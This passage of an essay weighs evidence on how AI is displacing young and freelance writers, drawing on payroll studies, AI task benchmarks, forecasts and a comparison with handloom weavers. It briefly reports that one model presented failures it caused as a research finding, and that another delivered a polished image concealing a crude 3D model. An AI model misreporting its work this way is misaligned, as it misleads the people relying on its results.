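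Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whose work AI World summarises, compared firms instead of occupations. They used CVs and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to introduce AI. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment continued to grow. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they hire.

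The gap can arise without young people's jobs disappearing. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a relative gap of about 12 per cent in the main US labour-force survey, after subtracting the equivalent gap for older workers. But the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, so most of the gap came from growth in the comparison groups.

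### Rival explanations

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the 2025 paper's diagnosis was "flawed" and raised interest rates as one alternative explanation. American rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms often hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group lagged behind growth in the least exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026.

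| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Allowing for interest rates makes no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates relies on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on consultancies or publishers.

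Pandemic over-hiring does not fully explain why young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen relative to the least exposed. During the pandemic, this relative employment rose by about 13 points, partly because knowledge workers were more likely to keep their jobs. That gain was gone by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years and went about 17 points further. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the results, so the cuts that followed the technology industry's hiring boom cannot explain most of the gap.

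**Remote work and offshoring.** Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people, possibly because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found a link, so the choice of data seems to matter. They also found a gap among jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists, which counts against remote work as the explanation. It counts less strongly against offshoring, because these jobs also include bookkeeping, which firms can send abroad.

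Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. This may be because disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Or AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates. But the gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates, so worse education cannot be the whole explanation.

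With all three adjustments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −19 points to +3, so AI could account for nearly all of the gap or almost none of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in their summary of the new results that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

### Evidence from France, Canada and Scandinavia

France had a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the French central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined permanent contracts among people aged 21 to 29. The researchers had a language model score occupations by whether AI could do the tasks, how much expertise the tasks required, and how much they depended on physical presence or human contact. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed to AI.

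According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires fell by 28 per cent, or about 75,000 a year, in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. But the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Total employment did not change noticeably more at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms.

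Hiring can fall steeply without reducing employment much if departures fall too. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people, and 300 join and 300 leave each year. If hires fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, 216 join and 231 leave, so employment shrinks by only 15 people a year. Fewer departures may also cause some of the fall in hiring, since employers have fewer posts to fill when people stay.

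The evidence in Canada is more mixed. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI.

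The ages of the young people affected also make AI a less likely cause of the recent rise in youth unemployment. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, attributes more than 89 per cent of the rise to weak hiring, but finds the problem concentrated among teenagers. Few teenagers would have been applying for jobs as analysts or editors.

Yet research at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, while the two groups continued to lose or leave jobs at almost the same rate. These findings are compatible if a weak economy reduced hiring everywhere and something else reduced it further in exposed jobs. Swedish research fits that reading. Örebro University's *Generative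 AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, but finds young people losing ground to older workers in AI-related fields.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found little effect on earnings or hours. The study predates the latest widening of the American gap. Data on the earnings and hours of people in work also cannot show the loss to people whom employers never hired.

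### How far firms have adopted AI

AI can reduce hiring only where firms use it or expect to. The French central bank surveyed about 7,000 firms from February to April 2026 and found that two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The share was 64 per cent among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83 per cent among those with 1,000 or more.

Most of this use was in support functions. Only 31 per cent of the firms using AI, or about a fifth of all firms surveyed, had already seen productivity gains. A lack of uses for AI was the most common main obstacle to using it more, named by 38 per cent. The survey distinguished experimental, limited and intensive use, but these categories do not show how many firms had handed whole tasks to AI. A firm whose staff sometimes use a chatbot to improve their emails counts as a user, as does one that has stopped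 hiring translators.

In a June 2026 review, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) called firms' adoption of AI "modest", though it noted that finance and IT had seen the first redundancies attributable to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites a Statistics Canada finding that almost 90 per cent of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

Genre and Parpais report that French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years and to bring larger productivity gains, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, AI, unlike machinery in the cotton trade, will not bring in many new customers through lower prices. Competition could still force prices down later, since rivals can undercut a firm that keeps its savings as profit.

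### Why newcomers kept entering weaving

In the ADP data, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell by 11 per cent in less than four years, while their base pay kept up with that of other workers. Handloom weavers' pay, by contrast, collapsed while newcomers were still joining the trade.

Nobody limited entry to handloom weaving, and a merchant who paid by the piece risked little by trying out a beginner. A salaried job, by contrast, exists only if an employer creates it. Employers are reluctant to cut salaries, but they can easily leave a junior post unfilled.

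So far, the drop in entry-level hiring has protected people who already have jobs, since fewer newcomers are competing with them. American telephone operators are the closer parallel, because their occupation aged as openings for beginners disappeared. But operators over 25 also became less likely to be working at all after their exchange was automated, and the ADP data show no comparable loss among experienced knowledge workers.

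Young people who cannot get a salaried job can still try freelance writing, where, as in handloom weaving, no employer limits how many people can start. The number who have done so is unknown, because ADP's records include people only while they work for one of its clients.

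## Tests of AI on professional work, and expert forecasts

Payroll records show displacement only after employers have acted. Testing AI models on professionals' tasks can show earlier what the models are able to do, but the results differ widely between tests. In February 2026 the best model matched or beat human experts on 74 per cent of the office tasks in one test and 4 per cent of the freelance projects in another.

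### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model by its "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people, though the model may need only minutes.

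Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, so if the trend continued, a model in late 2027 would have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

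Few employers would accept a worker who failed half of the time. METR also estimates horizons for higher success rates, using a curve that relates success to the length of the task. It amounts to:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ human time for the task)^*k*

where *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *k* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours. An employer who needs the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, can give it tasks of up to 6¾ hours. One who needs 95 per cent, or 19 to 1, can give it tasks of only 1.4 hours. How soon AI becomes useful in a job therefore depends heavily on what a mistake costs.

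The horizons are rough estimates. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if those times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An estimated horizon of 27 hours could then be 12 hours or 62. But at the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

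Even people who follow the trend closely have struggled to predict it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's figure was close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

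The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for anyone using the chart to predict displacement. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, the tasks come from programming and AI research, and the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace. It leaves out most of what translators, reporters and lawyers do, including anything that depends on dealing with a client or a source.

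The November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that pass a check. A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether an article is worth publishing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score too, so the gap may not protect writers.

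Everyday work can be harder for AI than METR's tasks, even at software companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam probably exaggerates the gap, since METR measured 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and the horizon at 80 per cent must be shorter. The 6¾ hours from the example above would still be 34 times OpenAI's figure.

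### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two tests come closer to the work of most knowledge workers. The first, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations that people do largely on a computer, in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as compiling a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. A task takes a person seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the best model in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60 per cent of comparisons and tied 14 per cent. Today's models would probably do better.

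The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's at least as good.

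When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 passed on 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. The testers also improved the set-up, so better models explain only part of the rise. The first systems had an hour for each project, while the latest had up to 24 hours and a second AI that criticised drafts and sent them back for revision.

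Two further tests show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and its makers revised the tasks to be harder for AI. The top score was 30 per cent in February, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5 per cent on what appears to be a revised version. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose only fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. The best model scored 12 per cent.

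| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 75.5% (revised version) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | Specialist work in 11 fields | Not given | 12% (November 2026) |

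The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index seems to come more from the kind of output than from the length of the projects, since models are weaker with images, sound and 3D software than with text. Brand and Burnham give length as one reason for the gap, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

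AI's low score on the Remote Labor Index should not reassure writers much, because the index contains mostly multimedia work. Its projects had to produce results that judges could see or hear. GDPval is closer to what writers and analysts do, but it may overstate AI's ability because people invented its tasks for the test and supplied everything needed to complete them.

### Why a good score does not replace a worker

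A score becomes easier to interpret when it is converted into hours. Suppose a person checks everything the AI produces and redoes the failures from scratch:

human hours = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task by hand

If a person checks the AI's work and redoes the task from the start when it fails, a seven-hour task with a 74 per cent success rate and an hour of checking would take 2.8 hours of human work on average, a saving of 60 per cent. A 29-hour freelance project with a 15.8 per cent success rate and two hours of checking would take 26.4 hours, a saving of 9 per cent. The savings would be larger if people could repair failed work instead.

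AI also costs much more to use on a long project than on an article, which a model can draft for a dollar. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each freelance project, for which clients had paid an average of $600. Most projects cost less than the limit, but at the full $150, each project that passed would have cost about $950, including failed attempts.

Checking the work can also be difficult. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, but the good-looking picture it delivered came from an image generator. A client would have had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which passed GPT-5.5's work almost three times as often as the human judges did.

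Brand and Burnham stress that all of these tests consist of a single request with clear instructions. In an ordinary job, people have to find out what the client wants and then adjust the work as the client reacts to it. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI will take over whole jobs.

To get closer to ordinary work, the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 per cent of the criteria for a human employee's work, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs could not produce an answer,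 then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

This result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks, since a test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing. Epoch had removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

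AI can also displace people without being able to do anyone's whole job. Suppose ten analysts spend half their time on tasks like those in GDPval, and AI saves 60 per cent of that time. Their employer could then get the same work from seven of them. Whether it would cut three jobs depends on how much more analysis its customers would buy at a lower price.

### What forecasters expect

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

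We can infer little about writers from these dates, because the forecast is for *every* occupation and so depends on the one that AI masters last. If AI came to outperform top professionals at an even pace across occupations between 2027 and 2047, it would do so in half of them by 2037. Outperforming the top tenth of an occupation is also much harder than taking work from its average member. On the other hand, anyone who thinks AI might not outperform top professionals in every occupation this century would give a later date overall. The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before Fable 5's result on the Remote Labor Index and METR's November update.

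People who work at AI companies expect rapid progress. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reported that 91 per cent of the staff who answered the company's August survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so differed mainly about the future. Staff may know more about unreleased models, but people who expect great things of AI are also more likely to join an AI company, and many staff profit if investors share their view.

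The staff and the institute's panel also answered very different questions. Someone could, without contradiction, expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and expect AI to need another twenty years to beat the best lawyers, teachers and editors at everything they do.

Some outside forecasters expect faster change than the panel does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, AI will become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, so one uncertain estimate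 can move such forecasts by a year. If the forecasters are right about AI research, other occupations could follow much sooner than 2047, but only if faster research also leads to a way to train models on work that is hard to check.

### Whether organisations will slow AI down

All of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. The equivalent date for the power loom is 1785, not the later years when weavers lost their pay or work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

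For example, a publisher with a model that drafts well still has to decide who will check the drafts, who is responsible for a libel, whether authors and readers will object, and what its editors should do instead. A better model does not speed up those decisions. Most of the French firms surveyed in early 2026 used generative AI, but few had seen productivity gains, which is consistent with this argument.

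The main reply is that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could shorten the process. A mill owner had to put up a building and buy an engine before the first power loom could run. An agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can use the programs a firm already has, as the agents in the Remote Labor Index did by looking at the screen and clicking. It could also do some of the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases. New firms could use agents from the start, which would spare them from reorganising, and undercut established firms.

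The disagreement depends largely on whether firms must reorganise each time AI improves. If they must, the speed of reorganisation will continue to determine the speed of displacement. If the difficult part is introducing the first agent, a firm can then replace it with a better one in an afternoon, and displacement could keep up with improvements in AI from then on.

OpenAI's data offer some support for the second possibility. Newsroom America reports that weekly requests per active business user to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5 times between April and November 2026, and that usage grew faster when models improved on tests such as GDPval. But these customers had already adopted AI, technical departments led the growth, and a request does not necessarily replace paid work.

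Freelance work needs much less reorganisation, because a client can stop hiring a copywriter from one day to the next.

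## What the weavers' record implies for writers

However quickly the work disappears, an occupation shrinks only as fast as people leave it or stop joining it. A short calculation combines the two:

yearly loss = share who retire + share who leave for other reasons − share who join

years to halve = log 0.5 ÷ log(1 − yearly loss)

If nobody joins and 3 per cent retire each year, the occupation halves in about 23 years. If 10 per cent also leave each year for other reasons, it halves in about 5 years, and if 30 per cent do, it halves in less than 2.

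By Wood's counts, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, the handloom weavers are in the middle of this range. Their number fell by an average of 9 per cent a year between 1831 and 1850, a rate that halves it about every seven years. It fell by 7 per cent a year until 1839 and then by 11 per cent a year until 1847. If 3 per cent of the weavers died or retired each year and nobody joined, another 6 per cent a year gave up weaving.

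American writers leave their occupation almost as quickly in ordinary times. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, the United States had 140,300 jobs for writers in 2025. The Bureau projects 11,900 openings a year until 2035 and almost no change in the total. It does not count a move between writing jobs as an opening, so nearly all of these openings replace people who left the occupation. This implies that about 8.5 per cent of writers leave each year. If no one new joined, the occupation would halve in about eight years, even if AI never drove out an established writer.

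Eight years is probably too short, because many of the people who leave an occupation have only recently joined it. Without newcomers, writers would leave less often. But the number of writers depends heavily on recruitment. If half as many people joined as now, and departures stayed the same, the occupation would halve in about 16 years.

Two other declines provide a comparison. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* reports that American manufacturing employment fell from 19.6 million in June 1979 to 11.5 million in December 2009. That averages 1.7 per cent a year, but the jobs went in five drops, each during a recession, and never fully came back. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that Canada's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce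 by 2030. Over five years, that would be almost 6 per cent a year.

| Case | Lost each year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, 1979–2009 | 1.7% | 40 years |
| Retirement only, no newcomers | 3% | 23 years |
| Canada's Translation Bureau, planned | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Handloom weavers, 1831–39 | 7% | 10 years |
| US writers, if newcomers stopped | 8.5% | 8 years |
| Handloom weavers, 1839–47 | 11% | 6 years |
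| Retirement plus 10% leaving | 13% | 5 years |
| Handloom weavers, 1856–62 | 29% | 2 years |
| Retirement plus 30% leaving | 33% | Under 2 years |

Translators' own plans suggest that their numbers will fall no faster than the weavers' did. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's translators' association in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29 per cent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. If all of them left, the loss would be 11 per cent a year over three years or 3 per cent a year over ten. In Britain, 66 per cent of 381 translators surveyed in 2024 intended to stay for at least five years, according to the Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026). If all the others left within five years, the loss would be 8 per cent a year.

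There are also signs in the Quebec survey that few people are joining the profession. Only four respondents, or 2 per cent, had two years' experience or less. In an occupation with 40-year careers and steady recruitment, the share would be at least 5 per cent. This is weak evidence, since the number is small and some beginners may not have joined the association yet. But of the 48 respondents who could supervise trainees, 23 had become less willing to do so or had stopped. Quebec's translation degrees must include a work placement to count towards certification, so a shortage of supervisors could reduce recruitment further.

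### How pay can fall while numbers hold up

Pay can fall before employment does, because a cut in piece rates affects everyone at their next job, while people usually have to find other work before leaving an occupation. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of handloom weavers was still growing, but their combined pay fell from £184,000 to £99,000 a week, based on Wood's averages. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) puts their real wages at about a quarter of the peak, before they fell further.

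The same could happen to freelancers who work through agencies. If an agency cut its rate by 15 per cent a year and lost a net 5 per cent of its translators each year, after four years the rate would have fallen by 48 per cent and the number of translators by only 19 per cent.

This can happen only if the agency still needs people and its translators cannot get better-paid work. Many translators seem to stay despite poor pay. Only a quarter of those in the British survey felt fairly paid for their experience, so at least 41 per cent planned to stay for five years without feeling fairly paid.

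Translators who correct machine drafts most closely resemble the weavers, and people who clean up AI-written text may resemble them too. In *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, Southern (2026) cites a Guardian report that listings for this cleanup work have risen by 87 per cent and that freelancers complain of low offers. The work is new, but displaced writers can all compete for it, which helps keep pay low.

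Freelance journalists were accepting lower real pay long before ChatGPT. Novak and Byers (2026) report data from the National Writers Union in *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000*. American consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so a rate that has stayed the same in dollars has lost almost half its value. AI cannot have caused most of that loss, but it could make rates harder to raise.

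Writers of small commercial texts are losing work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count by Vollna, a data company, of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects. In that count, writing posts fell by 32 per cent in 2025 and translation posts by 20 per cent. If writing posts kept falling at that rate, they would halve in less than two years. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less.

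In ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), which had 573 respondents, the median day rate for British freelance copywriters was £440, up 10 per cent in two years. This counts against a general collapse in pay, but a day rate does not show how many days people worked. A copywriter who went from 150 days at £400 to 120 days at £440 would be earning £7,200 less a year. The median could also have risen because the cheapest copywriters left the trade.

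### Where the comparison breaks down

Power looms spread slowly because each one needed space in a mill and a share of an engine's power. Britain took 20 years to go from 2,400 power looms to 100,000. AI also needs buildings full of machinery, but one data centre can serve clients worldwide, and they can start using a new model the day it comes out. This makes displacement faster, especially for freelancers. The effect is smaller for salaried staff, because their employers usually have to reorganise work first. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) notes that technology has tended to change occupations gradually.

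AI may also enter the jobs that displaced writers would move to. The power loom could only weave, so a weaver's son who became a miner or a builder was safe from it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that earlier waves of factory automation left coordination, such as planning, scheduling and negotiating, to people, and that this work absorbed many who had lost other jobs. AI agents can now attempt some of it. But Zhang concedes that they are far from reliable enough to do it unsupervised, and cites a 2025 review in which only 9 per cent of the industrial systems it covered had evidence geared to real deployment.

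The jobs closest to writing also consist largely of producing text. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists editing, public relations, technical writing and journalism among the similar occupations. Salaried American writers earned a median of $76,910 in 2025, against $50,980 for all occupations, so a typical writer who moved to a typical job in another field would take a pay cut of about a third. The Bureau expects the most new jobs in health care and social assistance, where many positions require training that writers do not have. A lack of alternatives makes pay fall faster and further, but it makes the number of workers fall more slowly, because people with nowhere better to go stay in the occupation.

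Demand for writing probably has less room to grow than demand for cloth had. Someone who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute reads about 5.5 million words a year, whatever the price, so cheaper books would mostly compete for the same hours. Companies can use far more text than anyone will read closely, but AI can supply most of the extra. Limited demand therefore speeds up the loss of paid work. It also means that using AI protects writers less, because faster writers need more demand to stay busy.

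Demand for newer kinds of work has grown faster than pay for it has fallen. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell by 13 per cent, which implies that total pay rose by about 65 per cent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours than other projects. Both findings can be right if AI-related projects have become smaller but are still larger than others. Writers gain from this growth only if they can do the new work, and nearly half of the AI-related posts in IT and networking ask for expert experience.

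Few buyers of plain calico cared who had woven it, but some readers care who wrote a novel or a newspaper column. This preference should slow displacement for authors with a following and for reporters whose readers want to know that a person was at the scene. It does little for people who write anonymous web pages. It also depends on readers knowing which texts a person wrote, since in blind tests readers have sometimes preferred AI prose.

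Savings or welfare benefits can let a writer refuse very low rates and spend a year retraining, which slows the fall in pay but speeds up departures. The weavers' parish allowances topped up earnings at the loom, so they sped up the fall in pay and slowed departures. This difference is smaller than it looks in the United States, where 65 per cent of writers are self-employed and usually cannot claim ordinary unemployment insurance.

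On balance, these differences suggest that paid writing work will disappear faster than hand weaving did. They are much weaker evidence of how fast the number of writers will fall, because writers have few good alternatives and could stay in the occupation after much of the work has gone.

### Whether unrest is likely

Unlike most weavers, today's writers can vote, and so can the larger groups of office workers who face similar pressure. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that this will make little difference. Workers have rarely kept a new technology out for long, even when they belonged to an elite. British textiles employed as many as a million people, but the Luddites never had more than a few thousand active members, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Most people expected to gain from cheaper cloth. Likewise, most people would welcome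 lower legal fees, even though junior lawyers may lose their jobs to AI.

The Luddites' defeat is weaker evidence than it seems. Their opponents controlled Parliament as well as the army, so the result does not show what most people wanted. Transformer acknowledges that wages stagnated for decades while profits rose, so it is doubtful that the public stayed quiet because it was benefiting. Transformer also points out that the people now at risk make up a much larger share of the population than skilled textile workers did, and have far more influence over politics and the media.

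Writers alone are too few to matter much in an election, since they hold fewer than one in a thousand American jobs. Office and administrative workers hold about one in nine, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that group to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other group. That would be a fall of only 4 per cent in ten years, slow enough for retirements to absorb. A faster decline would give politicians a much stronger reason to respond.

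Writers are growing more hostile to AI, but they are also using it more. In 2026, 64 per cent of the British copywriters said they would press a button that erased generative AI from the world, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who used it rose from 69 to 74 per cent. A copywriter who gave it up alone would lose work to those who did not, much as a weaver who refused a low rate would have lost work to a neighbour who accepted it.

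The riots of 1826 and 1830 broke out in bad years, in places with machines nearby. Writers mostly work alone, and the machines that compete with them are in distant data centres, so loom-breaking has no obvious modern equivalent. Lawsuits, strikes by the unionized minority, and pressure on legislators are more likely. If AI job losses come in waves, as the losses in American manufacturing did, anger will probably peak during a recession, when displaced workers have the fewest alternatives.

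Such pressure is unlikely to keep AI out of writing, because clients can use it privately and nobody can reliably tell. But protest can slow displacement without stopping the technology. For example, a rule that a qualified person must sign off certain translations would keep some translators employed for longer. The weavers asked for similarly limited protection, and Parliament refused. Legislators whose own voters are losing work have more reason than that Parliament did to grant some protection.

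### Slow, middle and fast cases

The three cases below apply the shrinkage calculation to the 140,300 American writing jobs of 2025. The slow case follows the official projection, and the other two use assumed rates.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who join each year | 8.5% | 4.25% | None |
| People who leave each year | 8.5% | 11.5% | 28.5% |
| Jobs left after five years | 140,000 | 96,000 | 26,000 |
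| Time to halve | No real decline | 9 years | 2 years |
| Nearest match among weavers | The 1820s | The 1830s | 1856–62 |

In the slow case, AI reduces demand for some kinds of writing, but online media, advertising and reading for pleasure keep the total steady. The weavers of the 1820s show that pay can fall even when the number of workers holds steady. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster, and AI's recent progress makes that a serious possibility. Its reliance on the past shows in its forecast for translators, which projects 2 per cent growth by 2035 even though their share of American employment has been falling.

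In the middle case, AI drafts most routine text and people check it. Employers and clients hire half as many beginners, and established writers leave the profession somewhat faster than they do now. Many of those who stay accept lower rates for editing, so pay could halve before the number of writers does.

For writers to be displaced quickly, AI would have to write better drafts and check them well enough for clients to stop paying editors too. Experienced writers would also have to leave the occupation in large numbers. A recession could start this process if it made many clients cut their budgets at once and they then found they could manage without writers.

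The evidence from late 2026 best fits the middle case for writers as a whole, because openings for beginners are shrinking while most experienced people still have work. On Upwork, entry-level projects fell from almost 15 per cent of posts in 2024 to less than 9 per cent in 2025, Huxiu reports. The number of these projects then fell by 29 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the whole market shrank by 19 per cent. Work on small commercial texts is already falling at close to the fast rate.

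A fall in employment among experienced writers would be the clearest sign that the middle case was turning into the fast one. The American payroll data showed no such fall among experienced knowledge workers up to June 2026. A steady flow of beginners into paid writing would point to the slow case.

The time needed to edit AI drafts would be an earlier warning sign. If it soon falls sharply, both editing work and pay for unaided writing will shrink. If it hardly changes as models improve, the fast case becomes much less likely.

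The next economic recovery will also help show how much of writers' lost work was due to the weak economy. If clients return, much of it probably was; otherwise, clients have probably learned to do without writers. After past slumps, neither weavers' rates nor American factory jobs fully recovered.

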